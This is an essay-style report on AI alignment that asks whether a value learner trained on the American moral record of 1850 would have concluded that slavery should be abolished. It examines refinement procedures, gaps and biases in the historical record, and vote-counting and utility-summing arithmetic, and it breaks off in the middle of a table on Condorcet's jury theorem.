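# Would an AI trained on American moral judgments of 1850 have concluded that slavery should be abolished?

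## The thought experiment and what would count as passing it

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act on the values people want them to act on. One of its unsolved problems is what to do if those people are wrong. Suppose a very capable AI had arrived in the United States in the 1800s, and its builders had aligned it with the values that prevailed around them. If the AI then permitted slavery, did its builders succeed or fail?

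The year 1850 suits the thought experiment because Americans had been arguing about slavery for decades, in print, in churches and in Congress. Slavery was still legal in fifteen of the thirty-one states, and some 3.2 million people were enslaved. An AI that learned its values from these Americans would have encountered arguments both for and against slavery, so its conclusion would depend on how it handled the disagreement.

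By one common definition, an aligned system does what the people around it value. An AI that accepted slavery in 1850 would then count as a success, because the people around it valued slavery or put up with it. Most readers will want to call it a failure, and the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold would presumably agree, since they want machines to "aim for the moral high ground". But anyone who calls it a failure can no longer define alignment as just matching the values people hold. They need a further step between what people believe and what the AI acts on, and it has to be one that a builder in 1850 could have written down. Builders now need such a step too, because they cannot be sure that none of their own practices is wrong in the way slavery was.

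(Even "the values that prevailed" hides a choice. The 3.2 million had values too.)

### Where the question comes from

The idea goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find practices that now pass for "a normal and harmless institution", as slavery once did, but that later generations will call crimes. Later in the paper he imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He uses the example to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. He does not work out what an AI that applied his proposal to the Americans of 1800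 would have told them.

In the passage closest to the 1850 question, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear that they have made some deep mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job, and resolve to follow it themselves. "Study the Qur'an" is useless because the American would never take the advice, so they need "general heuristics strong enough to leap out of really fundamental errors". The passage doesn't mention slavery, but with a conscientious slaveholder in place of the programmers, it would be nearly the same as the 1850 experiment.

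Yudkowsky returned to the problem in March 2007 in *Archimedes's Chronophone*, an essay about a telephone to ancient Syracuse that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. If a caller recommends votes for women, which the caller's own culture already favors, Archimedes hears a recommendation that his culture favors, a virtuous tyrant. A careful philosophical case for equality before the law comes out as an equally careful case for the privileges of wealthy landowners. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, imagines the Greeks building the AI. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in combat. They also could not have told the machine to do "what is right", because a machine needs a question it can compute. In more recent forum posts, the setting is the 1800s and the question is whether an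 AI that allows slavery has been a success.

### How a value learner gets its values

A value learner is an AI system that infers what to value from human judgments, choices or texts instead of working from a fixed list. Today's language models are the closest existing example, and they acquire their values during training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. This doesn't commit it to a position on slavery. A model pretrained on the newspapers of 1850 could continue a Charleston editorial defending slavery or a Boston editorial opposing it, and how well it did each would depend largely on how many such editorials were in its training data.

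Next come human comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a scoring function $r$ to the choices, usually by assuming that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that a bigger gap in score means a more lopsided preference. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that eight judges in ten prefer the answer that excuses slavery. The fitted gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39. Further training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, and a model that always gives the top-scoring answer will excuse slavery ten times in ten. The two dissenting judges are still in the data but have dropped out of the behavior. In practice engineers penalize the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state, which softens the effect without reversing it.

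*ProgressGym* (2024), a paper on AI and moral progress, warns that this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, carries the blind spots of the people doing the comparing into the system. The paper calls the resulting danger value lock-in and cites the abolition of slavery as its example of the human moral progress that has worked against it.

More or better data may not fix this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that no amount of learning from people's choices can by itself make an AI ethical, because the people could be mistaken. Someone still has to decide whose behavior goes into the data, and whether to leave out people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable. In 1850 "fanatic" was the standard insult for an abolitionist, so a builder who left out the supposed fanatics would have excluded much of the best evidence.

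So a value learner also needs a refinement procedure, a rule that turns the raw judgments into the values the system acts on. These procedures fall into seven main families.

- Preference aggregation combines many people's judgments into one verdict by counting or summing them.
- Dissenter weighting gives extra influence to people who break with the majority.
- Coherence maximization keeps the set of beliefs that fit together best and gives up those that do not fit.
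- Extending stated principles means taking what a society already professes, such as "all men are created equal", and applying it to the cases the society has left out.
- Idealized reflection asks what people would judge if they knew more and reasoned better, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is its best-known version in AI.
- Trend projection forecasts where moral opinion is heading and adopts the forecast.
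- Revision through contestation leaves the values open to challenge and fixes a revision rule, which says what new evidence, testimony or argument may change them, and how far.

### Three verdicts, and the chance of none

In 1850, being "against slavery" could mean several things, and an AI could reach one of these positions without reaching the others. Restriction is the view that slavery should not spread, condemnation is the view that it is wrong, and abolition is the view that it should end everywhere, whether or not the owners consent.

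David Wilmot, a Pennsylvania congressman, opposed the spread of slavery without claiming a moral objection to it. In 1846 he proposed to bar slavery from any land the United States took from Mexico, because he wanted the West for white labor. The next year he told the House that he had no squeamishness about slavery and was pleading the cause of white freemen.

Abraham Lincoln held the second view but not the third. In 1837, as a young state legislator, he signed a protest calling slavery unjust and bad policy. It also said that spreading abolitionist doctrine made the evil worse, and that Congress had no power over slavery in the states. His position had changed little by 1849, when he drafted a bill to end slavery in the District of Columbia gradually, with payment to the owners, and only if the District's voters approved. William Lloyd Garrison, the Boston editor who had demanded immediate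 emancipation since 1831, rejected all of those conditions.

The verdicts also don't fall into a neat order. Senator Daniel Webster thought slavery was a great evil, but in March 1850 he refused to support a ban on it in New Mexico, arguing that the climate and terrain would keep it out anyway.

The question is about abolition, so only the third verdict passes. The weaker two are worth recording, if only because a result like Wilmot's could easily be misreported as a success. Restricting slavery's spread would not by itself have freed anyone in the South.

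A procedure might also return no answer. Yudkowsky wants an AI to leave the problem pending or shut down, rather than guess, if it finds humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate. That caution is sensible in a machine with vast powers. But American law permitted slavery in 1850, and a system that gave no answer would have left that law in force, so giving no answer fails this test.

### The rule against hindsight

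It is easy to build an AI that would have condemned slavery in 1850. If it were trained only on *The Liberator*, Garrison's weekly newspaper, it would call for immediate emancipation. But an AI trained only on *De Bow's Review*, a New Orleans magazine that represented the planters' views, would argue that the South could not do without slaves. Neither result is evidence about refinement procedures, because the choice of training text determined the verdict.

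Someone who does not know the answer must therefore be able to justify every input, weight and revision rule. This excludes "include the people who turned out to be right" but allows "include everyone the decision will govern", because a person with no view on slavery could defend the second instruction, and Americans had been defending something like it since 1776.

The rule requires a justification, not agreement. Most white voters of 1850 would have objected to counting the testimony of enslaved people. If their objection were enough to exclude it, the majority would be choosing the inputs as well as supplying most of them, which would rig the experiment in favor of slavery.

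*Archimedes's Chronophone* sets a stricter standard. The telephone blocks any argument whose maker already knew its conclusion, however neutral the argument sounds. This strictness makes historical sense because somebody, at some point, went from accepting slavery to opposing it without having set out to be persuaded, so the change cannot have begun with a search for arguments against slavery. But the standard is too strict for this test, since nobody alive can approach slavery without knowing the answer, and a reason can be good even if the person offering it had a motive. A more workable check is to apply the proposed rule to another dispute of 1850, such as whether to outlaw liquor, and see whether the reason for the rule still seems like a good one.

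A subtler kind of cheating happens after the results are in. Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering when programmers look through solutions for one they like, and he would allow them at most three tries. Choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the outcome. Someone who runs all seven families of procedure and then recommends whichever one returned abolition has likewise added up to 2.8 bits of hindsight, not counting any choice of settings within each procedure. A procedure that passes is therefore only weak evidence, unless there was reason to favor it before the test.

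Builders living in 1850 would have faced the opposite temptation, to override a machine that called for abolition. In Arbital's example, the Greeks look at their machine's output, find no glorious deaths in it, and are tempted to override it. Yudkowsky's paper considers appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who may look at the outcome and stop the machine but not otherwise steer it. A Last Judge drawn from the Congress that passed the Fugitive Slave Act in September 1850 would quite likely have stopped a machine that was about to free the slaves. The test is about the verdict the procedure returns before anyone can override or stop it.

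### What a pass would mean

All of this assumes that abolition is the right answer, and philosophers disagree about what makes it right. A moral realist thinks slavery was wrong in 1850 whatever anyone believed, so a procedure that reaches abolition has found a truth. An anti-realist thinks there was no such fact to find, so passing means reaching the conclusion that Americans of 1850 would have endorsed on reflection.

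The philosopher Catherine Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, argues that both moral realism and thoroughgoing anti-realism have trouble accounting for the change in views on slavery. Realists have to explain how "we" can be sure slavery was wrong when reflective people with the same basic emotions once thought it acceptable and had their own justifications. Thoroughgoing anti-realists have to deny that anyone learned anything. Wilson, writing about ancient slavery, holds that humanity did learn that slavery is wrong, and is interested in what argument, religion, protest, novels and autobiographies each contributed. That is close to the question here, since each refinement procedure is based on a guess about which of these helped people learn this.

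Arbital's article instead identifies what is right, for a given person, with what that person would want after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and coming to know themselves better. Anyone who accepts this is already using idealized reflection, one of the seven candidates, to define the right answer, so they cannot use slavery as a fully independent test of that candidate.

The forum post *Value evolution* raises a more hostile objection. It argues that every society will judge its own values to be the best, since it would already have adopted any it thought better. On this view, we can have no evidence that morality has improved since 1850, and a test with abolition as the right answer only measures how closely a procedure agrees with us. The objection has some force, since a pass would not prove that morality progresses or that it will go on converging. Forethought's *Convergence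 and Compromise* also expresses doubt that past moral progress gives much reason to expect convergence. But the test is only meant to show whether a given procedure gets from the 1850 record to abolition, and that is useful to anyone who thinks slavery was wrong, whatever their moral theory.

Gabriel makes a similar point about alignment in general. In practice, an AI has to work from somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not moral facts underlie them, so its builders don't need to settle the metaethics first. The test in the thought experiment is also the same either way.

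The realist and anti-realist readings differ over what it would mean if a well-built procedure, given the whole record, still favored slavery. The realist can say that the procedure missed the truth, while the anti-realist may have to say that it worked, and that the people whose judgments it used really would have endorsed slavery. How bad that sounds depends a good deal on who those people were, and whether the enslaved were among them.

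## What the record of 1850 contained and whom it left out

The federal census of 1850 counted the enslaved but recorded very little about them. The official totals below come from a Census Bureau compilation by Gibson and Jung (2002), *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race*.

| Group | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| White | 19,553,068 | 84.3% |
| Enslaved | 3,204,313 | 13.8% |
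| Free Black | 434,495 | 1.9% |
| Total | 23,191,876 | 100% |

The census left out most Native Americans and probably missed many Black residents, free and enslaved. *Black Demographic Data, 1790-1860* reasonably argues that if the Census Bureau still undercounts Black Americans today, despite trying hard not to, the antebellum censuses must have done so too.

The number of slaveholders depends on whether one counts only the owners or everyone in their households. James De Bow, who ran the census office in the 1850s and edited the planters' magazine *De Bow's Review*, later recalled there that an antislavery senator had put the number at no more than 150,000. De Bow's clerks went through the returns and found about 347,000, which is fewer than the number of free Black Americans. But De Bow pointed out that his figure counted slaveholding families, so many more people had a stake in slavery.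 *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) estimates from a one-in-a-hundred sample of the returns that slaveholders were about 4.7 percent of the South's free people, and that 26.6 percent of free people lived in a household with one.

They also found that slaveholders were more likely to be able to read and write than other free Southerners, and that many were lawyers, physicians and clergymen. This matters for a system that learns from text, because these people wrote the South's sermons, legal opinions and newspaper essays. A poor white farmer who resented the planters was much less likely to leave anything in writing, and about a fifth of free Southern adults could not read or write.

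For each free person, the census takers wrote down a name, an age and a birthplace, and for men an occupation. They listed enslaved people on a separate form under the slaveholder's name, with little beyond age, sex and color, and no names, marriages, occupations or family ties. According to the genealogy site AfriGeneas, southern senators amended the form to make it anonymous. Chiswick and Robinson write that southern congressmen feared a fuller count would help abolitionists. The official data therefore contain very little about each of the more than three million enslaved people, the largest group with a direct interest in whether slavery should be abolished.

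### The nearest things to opinion polls

Nobody polled Americans about slavery in 1850. The census compendium, republished in the U.S. Census Bureau's *1850 Census*, has a part on "moral and social condition", but its tables cover churches, schools, newspapers, libraries, wages and crime. The closest substitutes are a few elections in which slavery or the rights of Black Americans was the main issue. Women could not vote in any of them, and hardly any Black men could.

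Kentucky came nearest to a vote on slavery itself. In August 1849 its voters chose a hundred delegates to write a new state constitution, and opponents of slavery formed an Emancipation party and ran candidates. *Robert J. Breckinridge and the Slavery Controversy in Kentucky in 1849* (Howard, 1979) follows the campaign through the papers of its leading speaker, a Presbyterian minister who owned slaves. The party's platform called slavery contrary to the natural rights of mankind. The party polled thousands of votes but elected nobody, which Howard calls a total defeat. The convention then barred the legislature from freeing any slave without either the owner's consent or full payment, and required that those freed be removed from the state.

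The voters rejected a proposal that fell well short of abolition. The party proposed to free only people born after some future date, and to send them out of the country. Under the plan Breckinridge had published the previous December, those children would become free at twenty-five and then work until they had earned their passage to Liberia. Owners could sell them at any time before they turned twenty-five. The plan would have freed no one already enslaved in Kentucky. Breckinridge wrote that emancipation was not even "a main thing" except as a means to a more important end, a white Kentucky. In the terms used for the three verdicts, his party had reached condemnation but not abolition.

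Breckinridge blamed his defeat on voters who owned no slaves. Slaveholders were a small minority of the electorate, he argued, so the others must have beaten him, out of prejudice against Black people as laborers and as a race. He wanted an explanation for his loss, but the arithmetic supports him. The election was also a less reliable measure of opinion than a poll would be. Cholera was killing eight to twelve people a day in Lexington that July, many residents had fled, and both proslavery candidates in Breckinridge's county caught the disease, one of whom died.

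Voters in the free states decided whether Black men should vote on the same terms as white men, or whether Black people should be allowed to settle in the state. The published tallies differ slightly, so the figures here are rounded.

| Vote | Question | For Black rights | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1846 | Equal suffrage | 85,000 | 224,000 | 28% |
| Wisconsin, 1847 | Equal suffrage | 7,700 | 14,600 | 34% |
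| Illinois, 1848 | Ban on Black settlers | 21,000 | 49,000 | 30% |
| Wisconsin, 1849 | Equal suffrage | 5,300 | 4,100 | 56% |
| Michigan, 1850 | Equal suffrage | 13,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| Indiana, 1851 | Ban on Black settlers | 21,000 | 109,000 | 16% |

Indiana's vote came just after the cutoff, so a machine built at the end of 1850 could have used the debates that led up to it but not the result. In the state's constitutional convention, a motion to let Black men vote lost by 122 to 1.

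The one favorable result, in Wisconsin in 1849, mostly reflects low turnout on the suffrage question. Fewer than 10,000 men voted on it, while almost 32,000 voted for governor the same day. Officials treated the measure as lost because it had not won a majority of everyone who voted in the election. Years later the state's supreme court ruled that it had passed.

None of these votes was about slavery, so a learner that treated them as judgments on slavery would be misled. A voter who, like David Wilmot, wanted the West for white men could oppose the spread of slavery and still vote to shut Black settlers out of Illinois. Such voters seem to have existed. In 1848 the Free Soil party, which wanted to stop slavery from spreading, won about 10,400 votes in Wisconsin, well above the 7,700 for equal suffrage the year before. In Indiana, by contrast, more people voted against excluding Black settlers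 (21,000) than had voted for the Free Soil party (about 8,100), and neither figure measures opinion on slavery.

These votes still help show what a majority would have accepted. Most white Northerners who voted on equal rights for Black residents opposed them, and some did not want Black neighbors at all. A proposal to free three million people and let them live where they liked would have had to overcome opposition from those voters as well as from the South.

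### How many people wanted abolition

The best-known membership figure comes from the American Anti-Slavery Society, the national organization of the Garrison wing. In 1838 it claimed about 1,350 local societies and perhaps 250,000 members, or roughly 1.5 percent of the national population of 1840. Organizations tend to overcount their own members. The society also split in 1840 over politics and the role of women, and there is no equally good figure for 1850. But membership counts also omit anyone who wanted slavery ended and did not join a society, which was especially likely where members could be beaten for joining.

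Petitions included a wider range of people. In the late 1830s abolitionists sent Congress petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures, most often asking it to end slavery in the District of Columbia, where its power to do so was clearest. Women carried the petitions door to door and often outnumbered men among the signers. This makes the petitions unusually useful to a value learner, because signing one was among the few ways a woman could put a political judgment on the public record. But someone who signed a petition about the District did not necessarily support abolition everywhere. People also petitioned against Black rights. Delegates to the Illinois convention of 1847 received some petitions for equal rights and others demanding harsh laws against Black residents.

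Free Black Americans came far closer to agreement on abolition than any other group in the country. Gale, the reference publisher, reports in its overview of the abolition movement that virtually all of their community organizations favored abolition, including churches, schools, fraternal orders and mutual aid societies. This is evidence about organizations, and a few free Black Southerners held slaves. Chiswick and Robinson found twenty non-white slaveholders in their sample of just over three thousand, though some of these may have been holding relatives who were hard to free under the law.

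Nobody asked the enslaved what they thought of slavery, but what they did is on record, often in their owners' own words. Southern newspapers were full of advertisements for runaways, and in 1839 the abolitionist Theodore Weld used them in *American Slavery As It Is*, which quoted slaveholders describing the scars and brands by which a fugitive could be recognized. Owners also told the census takers of 1850 that about a thousand people had escaped within the year. That number is surely too low, and it is a poor guide to how many wanted to leave, because the penalties for being caught were severe and most people would have had to abandon family.

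### What the law kept out

Much of what is missing from the record is missing because somebody made it illegal or dangerous.

In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man living in Boston, published an *Appeal* that urged the enslaved to resist. When copies turned up in Savannah, Georgia's legislature responded, as Gale describes, with the death penalty for circulating writing meant to stir up insurrection and severe penalties for teaching slaves to read or write. Other southern states followed, though not all. Historians often estimate that between 5 and 10 percent of enslaved people could read, and far fewer had any means of publishing.

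The slave states did not let enslaved people testify against whites, and most also barred free Black people from doing so, though Louisiana allowed it and Delaware did in some criminal cases. Some free states, including Indiana and Illinois, also barred Black testimony against whites, and California followed in 1850. If an overseer killed a man in front of twenty enslaved witnesses, the case would usually leave no trace in the court records. A machine that learned about slavery from those records would therefore conclude that such killings were very rare. In Kentucky the ban outlasted slavery, and Howard notes that Breckinridge's sons later led the campaign to remove it.

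White dissenters had more protection, but not much more in the South. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed its pamphlets to ministers and other prominent Southerners. A mob in Charleston took the sacks from the post office and burned them, and the postmaster general told local postmasters that he would not force them to deliver such material. Congress declined to make this practice law, and in 1836 it forbade postmasters to hold back mail, but the ban had little effect. Southern censorship also reached moderates. In 1838 officials in Petersburg, Virginia, seized and burned an issue of a religious magazine as incendiary, even though its publisher, Breckinridge, was giving speeches at the time calling abolitionism a danger to society.

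In July 1835, James Birney, a former slaveholder, was about to start an abolitionist newspaper in Danville, Kentucky. Thirty local citizens wrote to warn him against it. They said that without a law to stop him, individuals had a right to act. Yet they also wrote, "All of us believe slavery a moral and political evil". Birney's printer backed out, and Birney took the paper to Ohio. The letter would be hard to label for a training set because it both condemns slavery and threatens an abolitionist, and both sentiments seem sincere.

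Some opponents of slavery also left the South. John Rankin, another antislavery minister from Kentucky, moved across the river to Ripley, Ohio, and nearly his whole congregation eventually followed. Each such move made the South's remaining writing look more united in favor of slavery without changing anyone's mind.

From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives censored its own proceedings with a gag rule, under which it set aside petitions about slavery without printing, referring or discussing them. John Quincy Adams, the former president, fought the rule until he got it repealed. Many of the petitions still exist, but someone who built a dataset from the printed debates would find few signs of them and could easily conclude that the public had not cared very much about slavery.

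A little algebra shows why this kind of gap is worse than an ordinary shortage of data. Suppose a share $p$ of the population favors abolition. Let $a$ be the chance that a person who holds this view leaves a trace in the record, and $b$ the chance for everyone else. Then the share of abolition-minded people in the record is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If people who favor abolition are as likely to be recorded as everyone else, the record shows their true share of the population, however small that likelihood is. As a hypothetical example of unequal chances, suppose that 30 percent of people favor abolition, and that they have a 10 percent chance of being recorded while everyone else has a 50 percent chance. The record would then show about 8 percent in favor, and collecting ten times as much text of the same kind would not change that figure. Statisticians call such data "missing not at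 random" because the reason a person is missing is related to what that person would have said.

The bias runs in both directions. In Boston or New York, committed abolitionists wrote far more than the average citizen, and in 1835 alone their national society printed more than a million pamphlets and papers. So $a$ was probably higher than $b$ for a white reformer in Massachusetts, and close to zero for a field hand in Mississippi. A builder could not work out the right correction from the text alone. But the laws against teaching, testifying and publishing were public, so a person in 1850, whatever their view of slavery, could have known roughly who was missing and why.

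### What got through

Some people who had been enslaved still managed to publish their testimony. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838 and in 1845 published his *Narrative*, which sold tens of thousands of copies within a few years. William Wells Brown, Henry Bibb, Josiah Henson and others who had escaped published their own accounts by the end of the 1840s, and Sojourner Truth's appeared in 1850. Their books describe sales, whippings and the breakup of families from the point of view of the people who suffered them. They also dispute the standard proslavery claim that slaves were content, by reporting that the writers themselves had not been.

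The narratives have obvious problems as data. There were a few dozen, while 3.2 million enslaved people wrote none. Most of the authors had escaped, and those who escaped were disproportionately young men from states near the border, so the record has much less from women or from people on the cotton plantations of the Deep South. White abolitionists often edited the books or added prefaces vouching for them, because publishers expected readers to doubt a Black author's word. Defenders of slavery said the authors had been coached. A careful AI builder could check many of the stories against court papers and runaway advertisements, and Douglass made his easier to check by naming his owners.

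The Black press began in 1827 with *Freedom's Journal* in New York. By 1850 its best-known paper was Douglass's *North Star*, a four-page weekly published in Rochester. Free Black Americans had been holding national and state conventions since 1830, and they printed the proceedings, which record arguments between people who agreed that slavery had to end but disagreed about how. At Buffalo in 1843, the delegates narrowly refused to endorse a speech by Henry Highland Garnet that called on the enslaved to resist. In August 1850, as Congress was debating the Fugitive Slave Act, a convention in Cazenovia, New York, adopted an open letter to those still enslaved, written in the name of people who had escaped. The letter is about as close as the record of 1850 comes to a collective statement by the enslaved.

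All of this would be a tiny fraction of a training set. A language model learns from text roughly in proportion to how much of it there is, and people who had been enslaved wrote or spoke far less than 13.8 percent of the words Americans printed, though 13.8 percent of the population was enslaved in 1850. The model's builder would have to decide whether to keep that weighting, without any instruction from the text.

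### A first attempt to measure the text

Researchers can also try to infer how people felt about slavery from the text of the period, rather than from votes and petitions. An early attempt, *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020), used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. A program places words close together if they tend to appear near the same other words. The paper used a separate set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 to the 1990s, built from books that Google had scanned, and aligned the sets to track how a word moved over time.

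They then needed a way to tell virtue from vice. From a dictionary of moral words compiled by psychologists, they took a list of positive words and a list of negative ones, and found the average position, or centroid, of each list. If $d_{+}$ is the distance from "slavery" to the positive centroid and $d_{-}$ the distance to the negative one, the method gives

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,d_{+} - d_{-}}}$$

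A word exactly between the two centroids scores one half.

In the early 1800s, the word "slavery" was near the border between virtue and vice. Over the next two centuries it moved toward vice, with an apparent drop around the 1860s. The fitted slope was -1.30e-04 a year (p < 0.05), or a fall of about 0.026 over two hundred years, on a graph that runs only from -0.05 to 0.05.

This border position is much too weak as evidence to show that Americans of 1850 were morally neutral about slavery, or that a value learner would have been. An embedding records which words appear near each other, and people on opposite sides of an argument use the same words. "Slavery is a sin" and "slavery is not a sin" both put "slavery" near "sin", and southern ministers often wrote the second sentence. A word could land on the border because people were neutral or because two camps each felt strongly, and 1850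 looks much more like the second case. Americans also used "slavery" for other things, such as taxation without consent or long hours in a mill, while slaveholders often preferred to speak of their "servants" or their "domestic institutions".

Words also change meaning. The same method classed "humiliation" as morally positive in the early 1800s, presumably because Americans then observed public days of fasting and humiliation, when being humbled before God was considered good. The change is in how people used the word, and it is little evidence of how they felt about humiliation in the modern sense.

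Xie and colleagues tested the method on the dictionary's own moral words, and it sorted them into positive and negative with 90 percent accuracy for the 1990s, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its scores also correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant thousands of words are, but only at 0.43, accounting for less than a fifth of the variation. The researchers did not expect a perfect match, since a word like "dessert" is pleasant but not virtuous. The ratings came from living people, however, and nobody can collect them from readers in 1850.

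The choice of text adds further doubts, because Google's collection isn't limited to American writing, and Britain had legislated against slavery in its colonies in 1833. The collection consists of books, whereas much of the American argument took place in newspapers, sermons and speeches. A book that sold a hundred copies can count as much as one that sold a hundred thousand. The moral dictionary dates from 2009, so its compilers already knew that slavery had been abolished. The slope covers two centuries, three quarters of which came after 1850.

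## Counting everyone's judgments

Suppose a builder in 1850 could get around the gaps in the record and question every American about slavery. The simplest refinement procedure would then be preference aggregation, which means counting or summing the answers. The builder would first have to decide whose answers to include, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine the results. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the builder cannot leave these decisions to the machine, because any vote on who may vote needs voters who were chosen beforehand. He points out that women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

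In the 1840s, Northern voters rejected equal suffrage for Black men by wide margins. An AI that let those voters decide whose moral judgments to count would have left out nearly everyone slavery hurt most. The calculations in this report count every American's judgments, which the rule against hindsight allows.

The builder could also ask people either "Is slavery right?", which calls for a moral judgment, or "Would your own life go better with it or without it?", which calls for a preference about one's own life. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that writers on aggregation often confuse the two. In their example, most users say they would personally enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted stories. That is good evidence of what users would like, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should generate such stories.

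Nearly everyone who was enslaved would have given the same answer to both questions, but white Americans might not have. An Ohio laborer could think slavery wrong and still prefer it to continue because he feared freed people would come north and compete for his job. His neighbor could approve of slavery while getting nothing from it. The choice of question matters because counting judgments would probably have kept slavery, while adding up interests would probably have ended it.

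### One vote each

A majority of the 23.19 million people in the census is about 11.60 million. Suppose that all 3.64 million Black Americans, enslaved and free, wanted abolition. The share of the 19.55 million white Americans who would have had to agree is

$$\frac{11.60 - 3.64}{19.55} \approx 41\%$$

(More than half of all Americans were under twenty, so this is hardly a realistic electorate. But both groups were young, and leaving out the children would not change the share much.)

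No vote on record comes near 41 percent for abolition. The Liberty party, the closest thing to an abolitionist ticket, won about 2 percent of the presidential vote in 1844. The Free Soil party won about 10 percent in 1848 by promising only to stop slavery from spreading. These figures leave out women and the many followers of Garrison who refused to vote under a Constitution they considered proslavery. But even if 30 percent of whites had favored abolition, about the share of Northern voters who usually supported equal suffrage, the total would have been 9.5 million, two million short.

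Condemning slavery might have won more support than abolishing it, because many white Americans called slavery an evil but opposed doing anything about it. The Kentuckians who threatened James Birney in 1835, for example, would have voted to condemn slavery but against abolishing it.

The result also depends on which states the builder includes. In the fifteen slave states alone, a majority for abolition would have required only about 22 percent of whites to join the Black population. Black residents outnumbered white ones in South Carolina, Mississippi and, narrowly, Louisiana, so abolition could have won there without any white votes. Southern politicians insisted that each state should decide about slavery for itself, and South Carolina would have abolished it if the state had counted everyone who lived there.

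### Adding up gains and losses

A count of votes ignores how much each person has at stake. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for summing instead, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why AI researchers often cite it. Suppose that every person, and the AI too, has preferences consistent enough to represent with a utility function, a numerical score for each outcome. Suppose also that they share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

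$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

He argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone with the same chance of turning out to be any member of the society would weight everyone equally.

To give slavery the benefit of the doubt, suppose that every free person gained from it, including free Black Americans. Let $g$ be the gain to each of the 19.99 million free people and $L$ the loss to each of the 3.20 million enslaved. With equal weights, the total comes out against slavery when

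$$3.20\,L > 19.99\,g, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{L}{g} > 6.2$$

It is hard to believe that the loss was smaller than that. A typical free person in Ohio gained perhaps somewhat cheaper cotton, while an enslaved person lost wages, physical safety and any assurance of keeping a spouse or child. Someone who did not know which American they would be would have to accept roughly a one in seven chance of being enslaved in exchange for that gain.

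The assumption that everyone gained is also far too generous to slavery. Chiswick and Robinson estimate that 26.6 percent of the South's free people, or about 1.7 million, lived with a slaveholder. If only they gained, slavery's total harm exceeded its total benefit once each enslaved person lost more than about half as much as each of them gained. Northern mill owners and shippers profited too, so the true threshold is somewhere between this one and the one that assumes everyone gained, but both make abolition look easy to justify. This is the first procedure that seems to pass the test, so its premises need checking.

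The reported loss depends on who is asked. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called slavery "a positive good" for both races, so a builder who asked him would have recorded $L$ as a gain. Asking the enslaved is better, but they did not always feel free to answer honestly. In his *Narrative*, Frederick Douglass describes Edward Lloyd, a Maryland planter who owned so many slaves that some did not know him by sight. Lloyd met one on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man said no, and a few weeks later Lloyd sold him to a Georgia trader. Douglass says this is why slaves almost always told strangers who asked that they were contented. Some enslaved people may also have adjusted their hopes to what seemed possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this as a general difficulty with relying on the preferences of oppressed people. Both effects would make the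 reported loss too small.

A second problem is whether anyone can compare one person's loss with another's gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such comparisons are possible but need a moral justification that utility theory does not supply. This worries me less here because the answer does not depend on a fine distinction.

Here the builder only has to judge whether being enslaved was more than about six times as bad as going without slavery's benefits, and a rough comparison is enough for that.

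The weights are a more serious weakness, because Harsanyi's theorem does not fix them. If each enslaved person's utility has a weight of $w$ and each free person's has a weight of 1, the break-even ratio becomes $6.2/w$. The Constitution counted three fifths of the slaves in allotting House seats. That fraction was a bargain over political power, not a measure of moral worth, but using it as the weight would raise the ratio to 10.4. A weight of one hundredth would raise it to more than 600. Many defenders of slavery held that Black people's interests mattered less than white people's, and a builder who uses equal weights has rejected that claim before adding anything up. The builder can justify equal weights without hindsight, but much of the case for abolition then rests on that justification rather than on the sum.

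The sum also makes a person's claim to freedom depend on how many other people there are. Delaware had 2,290 slaves among about 91,500 residents in 1850, so by the same arithmetic the loss would have to be 39 times the gain. In South Carolina it would have to be only about 0.7 times the gain. It seems absurd that someone enslaved in Delaware should have had a weaker claim than someone enslaved in South Carolina. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist this kind of aggregation, and doubts that engineers can easily build respect for them into a machine that learns by maximizing a score.

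### When larger groups do worse

Another argument for counting judgments is that a crowd may be wiser than its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge has the same chance $p$ of getting it right, independently of the others. A majority of three judges is then right with probability

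$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Adding judges makes the majority more reliable if $p$ is above one half and less reliable if $p$ is below it.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
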